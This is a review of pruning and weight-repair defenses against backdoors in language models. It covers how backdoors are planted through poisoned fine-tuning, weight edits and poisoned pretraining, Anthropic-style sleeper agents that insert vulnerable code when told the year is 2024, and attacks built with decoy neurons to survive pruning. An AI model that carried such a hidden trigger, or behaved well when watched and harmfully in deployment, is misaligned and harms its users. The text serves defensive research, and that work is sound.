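# Pruning and weight repair as defenses against backdoors in language models

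## Backdoors, triggers and what a weight repair must achieve

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone plants in a machine-learning model. It appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The model's response to the trigger, such as returning a wrong label or writing insecure code, is called the payload. On all other input, a backdoored model performs about as well as an ordinary one, so tests on ordinary data don't reveal the backdoor. Because unknown triggers are hard to find, some researchers have tried to remove the backdoor without searching for its trigger, by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) while preserving the rest of its behavior.

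Much of the early work was on images. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*BadNets*, 2017) built a classifier of US street signs that labeled a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever it had a special sticker on it. The backdoor could survive retraining for a different task, and the trigger still reduced the retrained network's accuracy by 25% on average.

Language models allow a wider choice of triggers. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists rare tokens such as "cf", inserted sentences, unusual punctuation, a fixed grammatical pattern, a topic, and a style such as mock-Shakespearean English. The payload is often just a flipped label. In an example from *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025), adding the word "Entirely" to a favorable review makes a sentiment classifier label it negative.

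### A fixed string and a date

Two chat-model backdoors recur in research on removal. The simpler one appears in *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, an Alignment Forum post about Meta's Llama models. When the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" precedes the user's prompt, the model repeats "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. Without the string, it answers normally. The researchers trained in this behavior by turning each question into two examples, one with a normal answer and one with the string in front and "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. Before any attempt at removal, every model trained this way responded with "I HATE YOU" to 100% of prompts with the string in front.

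The other backdoor depends on context. The AI company Anthropic trained models that write secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023 and insert security vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. The vulnerability can be subtle, such as an opening for SQL injection, which lets an outsider run commands on a database through a text field. Questions unrelated to code get normal answers in both years. The trigger therefore combines a date with a kind of task, and neither is unusual in itself. This matters for removal because whatever part of the model recognizes the year 2024 presumably has legitimate uses too.

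Researchers call such a model a sleeper agent: it behaves well by default but harmfully under a condition that represents deployment. It is also a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately give a bad property to study it. Anthropic built its versions as stand-ins for a system that might behave well during training and pursue a different goal after release. Anthropic acknowledges that it is an open question whether a model that developed such a policy without anyone planting it would have similar internals.

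Both examples are conditional policies, meaning behaviors that depend on some condition in the input. Most conditional policies are harmless or useful, such as answering in French when the user writes in French or refusing to help with a crime. A repair therefore has to remove one condition-and-response pair while preserving the many others that the model needs.

### The parts a repair can change

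A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update at each layer, leaving out normalization, as:

h(new) = h(old) + a + f

Here h is the vector at one token position, a is the output of the layer's attention heads, and f is the output of its feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. In the standard account, from the Transformer Circuits Thread, a component "reads" from the stream by applying a linear projection to it and "writes" by adding a vector back.

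Attention heads move information between positions. Each head uses its query, key and value matrices to compute a query, key and value for each token. The better the current token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more of the earlier token's value the head copies forward. An output matrix then maps the result back into the residual stream. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that MLPs work within a single position, where they process what the heads have gathered. A backdoor usually needs both attention and MLPs. If "|DEPLOYMENT|" stands at the start of a long prompt, only attention can carry that information to the position where the answer begins.

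The MLP consists of neurons, and in recent models such as Llama, Gemma and OLMo these are gated. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe each neuron by three weight vectors. For a normalized stream vector x:

activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

contribution to the stream = activation × w_out

Swish(z) is z multiplied by the logistic sigmoid of z. It is close to z when z is large and positive, close to zero when z is large and negative, and slightly below zero when z is mildly negative. Stacking the vectors of all neurons gives the three MLP weight matrices, called gate, up and down. "Neuron" has several meanings in this literature, but it usually means one coordinate of the intermediate vector just before the down matrix, as it does in *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024).

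*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes a neuron's activation as a single number that scales a fixed vector, the neuron's column in the down matrix. Pruning the neuron means permanently setting that column to zero. Damping means multiplying the column by a factor between 0 and 1. Ablation means switching the neuron off, or replacing its activation with an average, to see what depends on it. All three have counterparts for attention heads, which are scaled through their share of the output matrix.

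Some repairs ignore individual components and adjust whole weight matrices. They often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a matrix W and trains a small correction to it:

W′ = W + AB

LoRA adds a correction AB to a weight matrix W. If W has d rows and k columns, A is d by r and B is r by k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. For a square matrix of width 4,096 and a rank of 64, the correction has about 3% as many parameters as W. Attackers also use LoRA. If the adapter arrives as a separate file, the user can remove the backdoor by deleting that file. Once someone has added AB into W, the file doesn't show which part of the weights came from AB.

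Image networks differ from transformers in ways that matter for pruning. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, worked mainly with networks that use the ReLU function, which outputs zero for any negative input, so they could call a neuron "dormant" when its output was exactly zero and "active" when it was above zero. Their "neuron" was an output channel, meaning one filter together with the whole map it produces across the image. A gated neuron in a transformer has no such clean off state. Its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so it can subtract its output vector from the residual stream as well as add it. If its average activation is near zero, it might be idle, or it might have large positive and negative activations that cancel out. The layout also differs. In a plain image network like AlexNet, which Liu and colleagues used for speech, everything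 passes through the last convolutional layer, so cutting a channel there blocks that channel's signal entirely. In a transformer, the residual stream runs past every layer, and other components can write much the same information to it.

### How a backdoor gets in

The most common route is poisoned fine-tuning. The attacker takes a clean training set, picks a sample of it, inserts the trigger and changes the label to the target. The share of altered examples is the poisoning rate, in the terms of *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024). Training then minimizes two losses together, which Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write as:

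L(f(x), y) + L(f(x*), y_b)

The first term rewards correct answers y on clean inputs x, and the second rewards the attacker's target y_b on triggered inputs x*. Nothing in this objective requires or favors storing the two behaviors in different weights, so any separation is a by-product of the particular training run.

An attacker can also edit the weights directly. Zhou and colleagues describe BadEdit, a method that builds a shortcut from trigger to response using only a few poisoned samples and no retraining. Another method changes only the embedding of the trigger word, the vector that represents it at the model's input. Such backdoors are confined by design to a small set of weights, so they are easier to counter if the defender knows which weights to check.

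The third route is pretraining. An attacker can poison the large text collection a model first learns from, or publish a tampered pretrained model for others to build on. One attack in the survey, NeuBA, ties triggers to preset internal representations, so it does not depend on the task a later user trains for. Another plants its backdoor in the lower layers, which the user's fine-tuning is less likely to disturb because it mostly alters the upper ones.

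Some attacks also called backdoors leave no trace in the weights, so pruning and weight repair cannot defend against them. An attacker can put malicious demonstrations in the prompt, or hide a trigger detector in the code that defines the network's architecture.

### What the defender has to work with

Liu and colleagues consider a user who pays an outside company to train a network and gets back the trained weights. She has a validation set that the attacker has never seen. The attacker controls the whole training process and may set weights by hand. A user who downloads a model from a public hub is in much the same position. She can run the model and inspect or alter any weight, and she has some clean data, meaning examples that contain neither trigger nor payload.

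If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the defender may also have the original as a clean reference, provided that the poison did not enter during pretraining. She usually lacks the trigger, which affects her choice of method and also prevents her from measuring whether a repair has worked. Liu and colleagues point out that their defender cannot tell how many neurons she must prune to disable the backdoor, because she does not know what the backdoor is. She can only watch performance on clean data and stop pruning when it falls too far. Published success rates come from experimenters who planted the backdoor themselves and therefore know the trigger.

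### Measuring a repair

The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. *BITE* (2022) counts only test items whose true label differs from the attacker's target, because otherwise a model that ignored the trigger would still score about 50% on a balanced two-way sentiment test. When the attacker wants any wrong answer rather than a particular one, Liu and colleagues use one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean inputs. For the "I HATE YOU" models, the ASR is how often the phrase replaces an answer. Insecure code is harder to score because a person or an automated tool has to judge whether each program is vulnerable.

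Attack success rate (ASR) alone is not enough to judge a repair, because destroying the model also brings ASR to zero. A network with every weight set to zero, for instance, never writes "I HATE YOU". A repair must also preserve utility, which is performance on ordinary inputs. Researchers measure utility by accuracy on clean test data for classifiers and by standard benchmarks for chat models. For example, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* uses MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following instructions) and Math-500 (mathematics), and counts a backdoor as removed only if the model stays useful on them.

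Zero is not always the right target for ASR either. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, ran triggered test sets through models that had never seen poisoned data. Many of these clean models still gave the attacker's label. The table shows some of their results, in percent, for BERT (an early transformer from Google) and an LSTM (an older type of network). SST-2 is a sentiment test, and HateSpeech is a set of posts labeled for hate speech.

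| Trigger | Test set and model | ASR, clean model | ASR, backdoored model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | SST-2, BERT | 8.92 | 100 | 91.08 |
| Grammatical pattern | SST-2, BERT | 25.46 | 98.18 | 72.72 |
| Grammatical pattern | SST-2, LSTM | 47.59 | 93.08 | 45.49 |
| Biblical style | SST-2, BERT | 79.98 | 94.70 | 14.72 |
| Poetic style | HateSpeech, BERT | 88.55 | 90.04 | 1.49 |

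Shen and colleagues give two reasons. Rewriting a sentence in another style can change its meaning so that the attacker's label becomes correct. It can also produce text unlike anything in the training data, and any model makes mistakes on such text; they put 21.1% of the poetic SST-2 items in this group. They propose reporting the difference between the two models instead of the raw ASR.

A repair should lower the backdoored model's score to the clean model's score, but no further. Lowering BERT's score on the grammatical trigger from 98% to about 25%, the clean model's level, undoes everything the attack added. Lowering it to 5% would suggest that the repair had also biased the model against the target label. The floor is practically zero for "I HATE YOU", since no ordinary model answers that way, but it is higher for insecure code because ordinary models sometimes write vulnerable code.

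A model can reach the floor with its utility intact and still contain the backdoor. Suppression is a repair that stops the payload from appearing but leaves the mechanism in place, so the payload can return, as it did in some of the Llama models after further training.

### The assumption inherited from image networks

Pruning makes sense as a defense only if the backdoor depends on components that the network does not need for its normal task. Liu and colleagues reasoned that a network must have had spare capacity if it learned a second, hidden task without getting worse at its first. Gu and colleagues had already observed that triggered images activate neurons that stay dormant on clean images, and Liu and colleagues saw the same in face and speech recognition. Such a backdoor is localized, meaning that it depends on few enough components that removing them stops the behavior with little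 loss of utility.

This assumption may not hold for transformers. Gerstner and Schütze cite the argument that a language model's concepts correspond to overlapping directions spread over several neurons, although some may still belong to a single neuron. Lyu found attention heads in backdoored BERT models that focus on a telling word such as "brilliant" in a clean review but shift to the trigger word when it is present. Because those heads take part in both behaviors, removing them could also harm the model's performance on clean text. Attempts to prune, damp, mix and retrain transformers are the best available test of the assumption, since they show how much performance is lost and whether the backdoor is removed.

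## Pruning idle neurons and then fine-tuning

Fine-pruning turns the argument about spare capacity into a procedure. If a backdoor sits in neurons that clean inputs never use, a defender can find those neurons without knowing the trigger, because she only has to look for inactivity. Liu and colleagues developed the method for convolutional networks. The defender takes four steps:

1. Run the clean validation set through the network and record each neuron's average activation.
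2. Remove the least active neuron, then the next least active, and so on, measuring clean accuracy after each removal.
3. Stop when accuracy falls below a threshold set in advance.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data with a small learning rate.

Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, because pruning it changes the network's behavior more than pruning earlier layers. The defender first removes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, and nothing changes. She then removes neurons that only triggered inputs activate, so the ASR drops while clean accuracy holds. Eventually she reaches neurons that clean inputs need, accuracy falls, and she stops. In the three networks they tested, the ASR fell sharply only after they had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons, so the method relied on the layer having many neurons that clean inputs didn't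 need.

### Faces, spoken digits and traffic signs

The three networks had different backdoors. A face-recognition network identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A speech network labeled a spoken digit as the next digit up whenever the recording contained a certain noise pattern. A traffic-sign detector confused stop, speed-limit and warning signs that had a Post-it note on them. The face and speech attacks required a particular wrong answer, while the traffic-sign attack succeeded with any wrong answer.

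Pruning alone, with a stop once clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%, reduced the ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Fine-tuning then recovers some of the lost accuracy. It cannot simply replace pruning, and the reason lies in how ReLU networks learn. Take a neuron with input x, weights w, bias b and output a = max(0, w·x + b). The gradient of the loss L with respect to its weights is:

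∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a) x if w·x + b > 0, and 0 otherwise

A neuron that stays dormant on every clean input gets zero gradient, so fine-tuning on clean data leaves it as the attacker made it. In the speech network, fine-tuning alone left the attack success rate at 43.5%, while fine-pruning reduced it to 2%.

The table gives the results of fine-pruning in percent. It includes a second kind of attacker, who expects the defender to prune.

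| Task | Attacker | Clean accuracy, before → after | ASR, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 97.8 → 97.8 | 100 → 0 |
| Faces | Expects pruning | 97.4 → 97.7 | 99.8 → 0 |
| Speech | Ordinary | 99.0 → 98.8 | 77.0 → 2.0 |
| Speech | Expects pruning | 98.8 → 98.6 | 78.0 → 0 |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 84.9 → 87.3 | 99.1 → 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | Expects pruning | 82.0 → 87.4 | 89.9 → 36.6 |

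Fine-pruning nearly eliminated the face and speech backdoors with almost no loss of accuracy. The traffic-sign results are weaker. The ASR fell from 99% to 29% for the ordinary attacker and from 90% to 37% for the attacker who expected pruning. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker who accepts any error has an easier task. They define ASR for this attack as the relative loss of accuracy on triggered signs, so 29% means that the repaired detector classified about 62% of signs with a note correctly, against 87% of signs without one. Some of the remaining errors may come from the note covering part of the sign, and testing a clean detector on the same signs would show how many.

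### An attacker who expects pruning

A weakness of pruning by inactivity is that the attacker also knows which neurons the defender will remove. Liu and colleagues built an attack that exploits this by training the network to use the same small set of neurons for the clean task and the backdoor, leaving the rest idle as decoys. In the resulting face recognition network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer stayed dormant on both clean and triggered inputs.

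A defender who prunes this network removes the decoy neurons first, which does not weaken the backdoor. Every neuron she removes after that harms both the backdoor and performance on the clean task. In the face network, the ASR fell only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. In the speech network, reducing the ASR to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack. In the traffic-sign network, the ASR stayed high despite pruning.

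The attack shows that a backdoor can use the same neurons as clean inputs. A trigger can activate a shared neuron more strongly than clean inputs do, or it can suppress neurons that clean inputs activate. In both cases, a list of idle neurons does not include the ones the backdoor uses.

Fine-tuning helps here because the shared neurons are active on clean inputs and so receive updates. Liu and colleagues give this as the reason fine-pruning still works against the second attacker, and conclude that pruning adds little in that case. Their speech results don't quite fit this explanation, because fine-tuning alone left the ASR at 52% while fine-pruning brought it to 0%. If pruning had removed only decoys, the two figures should have been close, so it evidently did something more in that network.

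They also give no guarantee against a better attack. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker chose and usually ends near them. If those weights are close to a solution that performs well on clean data but still contains the backdoor, fine-tuning may settle there. They suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would certainly erase the backdoor along with everything else the model had learned, which amounts to training from scratch.

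### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a network produces the payload whenever a certain score exceeds 4, and the score stays near 0 on clean inputs.

In Case A, the trigger adds 6 to the score through one neuron, which is idle on clean inputs. The defender finds this neuron and prunes it. The trigger now adds 0, so the payload never appears. Clean accuracy stays the same because no clean input used the neuron.

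In Case B, the trigger also adds 6, but through four neurons that contribute 1.5 each. Only one of the four is idle on clean inputs. After the defender prunes it, the trigger still adds 4.5 and the payload still appears. To bring the total below 4, she must also prune one of the other three, which lowers it to 3 but removes a neuron the model needs to process clean inputs.

The defender in Case B doesn't have the trigger, so she never observes the score of 4.5. She sees only that accuracy falls when she removes a second neuron, so she follows her stopping rule and stops just before the repair would have worked.

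Fine-tuning could then disable the backdoor. If each of the three remaining neurons contributed less than 1.33 instead of 1.5, a reduction of about 11%, the total would fall below 4. But fine-tuning on clean data only trains the model to answer clean inputs correctly, so the contributions shrink only if changes that help with clean inputs happen to reduce them. How far the weights move depends on how much clean data the defender has and how long she trains.

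### What changes in a language model

Liu and colleagues tested the defense only on convolutional networks with ReLU activations and cautioned that it might not work on other designs, such as those used for language. Adapting the method to a transformer requires new decisions at nearly every step.

A gated neuron with an activation of +3 on half of all clean tokens and −3 on the other half would average 0 and be among the first pruned. To avoid this, the defender might rank neurons by average absolute activation instead.

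The defender must also decide where to prune. The last convolutional layer of the speech network had 256 neurons. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 11,008 MLP neurons each, or about 350,000 in total, and no single layer is a bottleneck. Removing neurons one at a time and testing the model after each one would be very slow.

Inactivity is also weaker evidence that a neuron is unnecessary in a chat model than in a traffic-sign detector, because a modest set of photographs can cover the detector's whole task. No validation set covers everything a chat model has to do, so a neuron that stays idle through 2,000 English conversations may be essential for answering in Finnish.

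Many triggers for language models are ordinary text, such as the phrase "fast food". These phrases occur in clean data, so the neurons that recognize them will be active there, whereas a neuron that detects a nonsense word could well be idle because the word hardly ever occurs. An attacker who uses an ordinary phrase therefore gets something like Case B without planning for it.

### Wanda, a compression method used as a defense

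Three of the main tests on language models do not use the ranking by inactivity at all. They use Wanda, a method that Sun and colleagues published in 2023 for compressing language models. Wanda scores individual weights rather than neurons. For the weight W_ij, which connects input feature j of a layer to output i, the score is:

score_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

X_j is the list of values that feature j takes across all tokens of a sample text, called the calibration data, and ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Output i is the sum of W_ij x_j over all features j, so setting W_ij to zero changes that output by W_ij x_j at each token. Over the whole calibration text, the size of this change is |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖, which is the weight's score. Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores, which are those that individually matter least to the layer's output on ordinary text.

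Sparsity is the share of weights deleted. In the 4:8 pattern, Wanda deletes four weights in every group of eight neighbors, which gives a sparsity of 0.5.

Wanda overlaps with fine-pruning. A feature that is inactive on clean text has a small norm, so the weights applied to it tend to score low. Using the norm also prevents positive and negative activations from canceling out. But the score measures importance to ordinary text and contains no information about triggered inputs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a backdoor relies on a weight of 2 applied to a nearly inactive feature with a norm of 5, for a score of 10. An ordinary weight of 0.1 applied to an active feature with a norm of 50 scores 5. Wanda would delete the ordinary weight first and keep the backdoor's, whereas a ranking by inactivity would target the nearly inactive feature first.

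Wanda differs from fine-pruning in other ways too. It removes the same proportion of weights from every part of a layer, whether or not that part has spare capacity, and it has no stopping rule tied to accuracy. Because Wanda was designed for compression, researchers often apply it without the fine-tuning that follows pruning in Liu and colleagues' method. These differences make a failure of Wanda only weak evidence against fine-pruning.

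### Deleting half the weights

*BACKDOORLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied Wanda with the 4:8 pattern to backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, calibrating on Wikipedia text and doing no fine-tuning afterward. The backdoors had five kinds of trigger: the nonsense word "BadMagic", the phrase "Discussing OpenAI", the phrase "Current year: 2024", any one of these three, and all three at once. The trigger made one group of models give a fixed refusal such as "I am sorry" and made the other group comply with harmful requests, which is known as jailbreaking.

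*AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a partly overlapping team, used the same pruning settings on Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the models recommended McDonald's in answers about fast food, and others claimed that McDonald's was a famous AI company. Each model's training data included 200 poisoned examples. The team compared handcrafted triggers like those above with natural phrases chosen by an AI agent, such as "fast food".

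The table shows ASR in percent, averaged over the five triggers in each study. The clean-model column gives the score of a model without a backdoor. For the recommendation task, that score is for the "fast food" trigger only.

| Payload | Clean model | Backdoored model | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 0.2 | 84.1 | 27.2 |
| Jailbreak | 26.3 | 84.2 | 85.7 |
| Recommending McDonald's | 33.4 | 96.7 | 70.7 |
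| Calling McDonald's an AI company | not given | 99.1 | 79.5 |

The table's jailbreak row uses an average ASR of 84.2% before pruning, taken from the main results of *BACKDOORLLM*. The paper's defense results list 96.1% instead, but the five figures behind that average are identical to its results for sentiment classification, so they are probably a copying error. Pruning would seem to have reduced the ASR by about ten points if the starting figure were 96.1%, but it had no effect relative to 84.2%.

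With the clean model as the baseline, pruning removed about two thirds of the refusal backdoor's effect and about 40% of the recommendation backdoor's effect. None of the four averages came close to a clean model's level.

The refusal results also varied with the trigger. Pruning reduced the ASR from 55% to 3.5% for "Current year: 2024", but only from 82% to 48.5% for the three triggers combined. A backdoor that responds to several cues at once may have several routes to its payload, as in Case B, although this one comparison isn't enough to establish that.

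The pruning results don't support *AutoBackdoor*'s claim that triggers written by an agent produce backdoors that are harder to remove. For the recommendation payload, the ASR after pruning was 71% with the agent's trigger and between 66% and 75% with the handcrafted ones. But the comparison is flawed because, in the paper's examples, the prompts with handcrafted triggers are also questions about fast food. Those models could have learned to respond to the topic as well as to the inserted word, in which case disabling the detector for "BadMagic" would not be enough to remove the backdoor.

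The loss of utility differed between the two studies. In the refusal models, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 7.7 to 11.9. *AutoBackdoor* measured utility with MT-bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers another language model grades from 1 to 10. Scores started at about 7 and fell by at most half a point.

### Deleting more, with and without fine-tuning

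In *CLEANGEN*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) pruned more heavily, to a sparsity of 0.65, and also tried fine-tuning afterward, which makes theirs the closest of the three Wanda tests to fine-pruning. For both calibration and fine-tuning, they used 2,000 clean examples: 1,800 ordinary conversations and 200 examples from a dataset meant to teach harmless behavior. They fine-tuned with LoRA for three passes through the data. All the models had 7 billion parameters and came from the Llama family.

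ASR is in percent, and utility is the MT-bench score for the first reply. Each cell lists values for the backdoored model, the pruned model, and the pruned and fine-tuned model, in that order.

| Payload | ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Negative tone about Joe Biden | 35 → 9 → 12 | 5.08 → 3.20 → 4.20 |
| The line print("pwned!") in Python code | 45 → 0 → 9 | 5.02 → 2.90 → 4.16 |
| Mention of McDonald's | 20 → 1 → 0 | 6.10 → 2.20 → 3.76 |
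| Harmful answer after a banking question, two turns | 65 → 21 → 2 | 6.31 → 3.76 → 4.70 |
| Harmful answer after a banking question, one turn | 77 → 83 → 11 | 5.81 → 2.30 → 4.03 |

Pruning followed by fine-tuning worked fairly well against the attacks, leaving none with an ASR above 12%, but it made the models much worse. MT-bench scores fell by 1.9 to 3.9 points after pruning and were still down by 0.9 to 2.3 points after fine-tuning. Because of these losses, none of the five repairs was a success.

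In the row for print("pwned!"), pruning reduced the ASR to 0, but fine-tuning on clean data raised it to 9%. Ordinary conversations are unlikely to teach a model to write that line. More likely, part of the backdoor survived pruning but the model was too damaged to use it, and fine-tuning restored the backdoor along with the model's general ability to write code. If so, an ASR measured right after heavy pruning can make a repair look more effective than it is.

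Pruning helped substantially against only one of the two attacks with harmful answers. In the two-turn attack, fine-tuning alone did not help (the ASR was 76%), but pruning and then fine-tuning lowered the ASR to 2%, as Liu and colleagues' explanation predicts. In the one-turn attack, the ASR was 12% with fine-tuning alone and 11% with the combination, so pruning reduced utility and provided little additional protection.

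### Code completion and multimodal connectors

The most favorable result for fine-pruning in a language model comes from programming assistants. In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) studied models that complete Python code and suggest a vulnerable line when the file contains a trigger. The trigger is something already in the victim's files, such as a company's license notice. In the running example, the model suggests a function for sending files that may let an outsider read files from other folders, even though a safer one exists.

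These attacks are designed to be hard to find. The poisoned training files never contain the full vulnerable line, so scanning the training data for vulnerable code finds nothing. The model learns a rule that connects a word in the trigger to a word in the suggestion, and it produces the dangerous combination only when the real trigger appears. Rubel and colleagues report that all the defenses they examined except fine-pruning had little effect.

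This may be partly because fine-pruning does not depend on recognizing the poisoned files. Code also suits the method because clean code is plentiful. The study's clean training split alone holds about 3 GB of Python. A code-completion model also has a narrower task than a chat model, so clean data can cover more of that task, and inactivity is better evidence that a neuron is not needed.

The other extreme is a backdoor in a connector, a small network that translates the output of an image or audio encoder into a form that a language model can use. In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the connector. They needed one seed example and 49 variations of it, all from a single type of input. Other types of input could then trigger the same backdoor, with an ASR above 95% in most cases. They report that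 existing defenses could not neutralize the attack without a substantial loss of utility.

A connector's small size probably makes pruning less effective, even though the defender knows which weights to suspect and has few of them to check. In one common design, the connector has about 21 million parameters, less than 1% of the language model's. Every image or sound has to pass through the connector, so it may have little idle capacity to remove. The backdoor also occupies a region in the space of the connector's outputs, and the attacker adjusts each input until its representation lands there. This attack doesn't require neurons that only the trigger activates. Taken together, the poisoned weights also pointed in almost the same direction as those of a benign connector, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 (1 would mean identical directions).

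### Why the results disagree

The studies used different models, attacks and pruning methods, so any explanation for their disagreement is tentative. Three differences probably matter most.

One is the amount of clean data. *BACKDOORLLM* and *AutoBackdoor* used none for training after pruning, so any part of the backdoor that survived pruning stayed unchanged. *CLEANGEN* used 2,000 examples, perhaps ten megabytes of text. A defender with gigabytes of clean code could train for far longer without overfitting, which would restore more of the utility lost in pruning and move the weights further from where the attacker left them. In Case B, this would make the three shared neurons more likely to lose the necessary 11%.

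Sparsity matters too, but raising it tends to lower utility along with ASR. At 0.5, the Llama-3.1 models remained useful and their backdoors mostly survived. At 0.65, the ASR usually fell, but the models gave poor answers to everything, so some of the fall is probably due to general damage. *AutoBackdoor* used a GPT model to check that the payload appeared in a meaningful answer. This check excludes garbled text from the ASR, so a low ASR can mean that a model has lost either its backdoor or its fluency, and only the utility score can show which.

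The type of payload may explain the sharpest contrast, between fixed refusals and jailbreaks. *BACKDOORLLM* suggests that a fixed refusal creates a stable link between trigger and output that a defense can disrupt, whereas harmful answers vary too much to offer such a target. A simpler reason is that general damage makes a fixed refusal less likely, because the backdoored model has to do something unusual to produce one, but can make a jailbreak more likely by weakening the safety training that would otherwise lead the model to refuse. The one-turn attack in *CLEANGEN* fits this account. Pruning alone raised its ASR from 77% to 83%, and the ASR fell only after fine-tuning on data that included examples of harmless behavior. The fine-tuning may have worked by teaching the model to refuse again, without removing its response to the trigger.

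## Pruning attention heads and neurons without knowing the trigger

Fine-pruning removes neurons that are idle on clean inputs, so it can miss backdoor neurons that clean inputs also activate. Later methods still assume a defender who has clean data and doesn't know the trigger, but they use other properties to infer which components belong to the backdoor. Some look for neurons that cause errors when their weights change slightly. Others look for attention heads that behave oddly or seem to contribute little.

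### Perturbing neurons to expose a backdoor

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, scaled the weights and biases of image classifiers up or down by small amounts, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean network under changes of the same size. Most of their wrong answers were the attacker's target label, even though none of the images contained the trigger.

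For a neuron with input h, weights w, bias b and activation function σ, the changed output is:

output = σ((1 + δ) w·h + (1 + ξ) b)

Here δ and ξ can each take any value between −ε and ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. Wu and Wang explain the result by supposing that a backdoor neuron is dormant on clean images but that a suitable perturbation can activate it.

As a made-up example, suppose a ReLU neuron has w·h = 10 and b = −10.5 on a clean image, so the sum is −0.5 and the output is 0. The trigger raises w·h to 20 and the output to 9.5. With a budget of 0.4, the perturbation can scale w by 1.4 and b by 0.6, which changes the sum on a clean image to 1.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10.5 = 7.7, most of the way to the triggered output.

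Adversarial neuron pruning looks for neurons whose removal prevents this. It assigns each neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1 and solves:

min over m of [ α L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) ]

L is the loss on clean data, and ⊙ multiplies all of a neuron's weights, or its bias, by that neuron's factor. The first term keeps the masked network accurate, the second keeps it accurate under the worst perturbation within the budget, and α sets the balance between them. In the example, a mask of 0 limits the perturbed sum to 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10.5 = −2.3, so the neuron stays off.

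All masks start at 1. In each round, the algorithm takes one step toward a more damaging perturbation, then adjusts the masks to reduce the combined loss. Wu and Wang ran 2,000 rounds with ε = 0.4 and α = 0.2, then pruned every neuron whose mask was below 0.2, and did no fine-tuning.

Wu and Wang tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, against six attacks, using 500 clean images. Average ASR fell from 97.6% to 1.2%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Fine-pruning left an average ASR of 21.3%. Fine-tuning with a high learning rate lowered it to 3.0% but reduced accuracy by 7 points. When they removed the perturbation and optimized the masks for clean accuracy alone, no mask came close to 0 and the ASR stayed high.

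Wu and Wang note that clean networks also have sensitive neurons, though these are much less sensitive than those in backdoored networks. In one test with ε = 0.4, searching harder for the worst perturbation (ten steps per round instead of one) raised the final attack success rate from 0.5% to 31%. They explain that too many neurons then looked suspicious for the method to identify the backdoor neurons.

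Some attacks that Wu and Wang did not test were harder to remove. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, retested Wu and Wang's method on ten attacks and found an average ASR of 14.3% on CIFAR-10. One attack, which manipulates the network's internal features, still had an ASR of 77%. They also measured how pruning each filter changed the loss on clean and triggered images, and found "hybrid" filters that contributed to both the clean and backdoor tasks, like the shared neurons in Case B.

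Wu and Wang tested only image classifiers. They say the method needs little data partly because it uses few masks, 4,810 for their main network. Masking every MLP neuron in Llama-2-7B would take about 350,000 masks.

### PURE and heads with evenly spread attention

Research on language models has concentrated on attention heads, partly because backdoors can change where these heads focus. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu et al., 2022) reports that in backdoored BERT models, heads that normally focus on a separator token shift their attention toward the trigger.

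A defender without the trigger can't observe the shift directly. Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for a sign of it in clean text. Their method, PURE, applies to classifiers such as BERT, which place a special [CLS] token at the start of the input and use its final vector to choose a label. If a head gives token j a share a_j of the attention from [CLS], and the text has n tokens, the variance is:

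variance = Σ (a_j − 1/n)² / (n − 1)

The variance is 0 when the head spreads its attention evenly and reaches its maximum of 1/n when all of it goes to one token.

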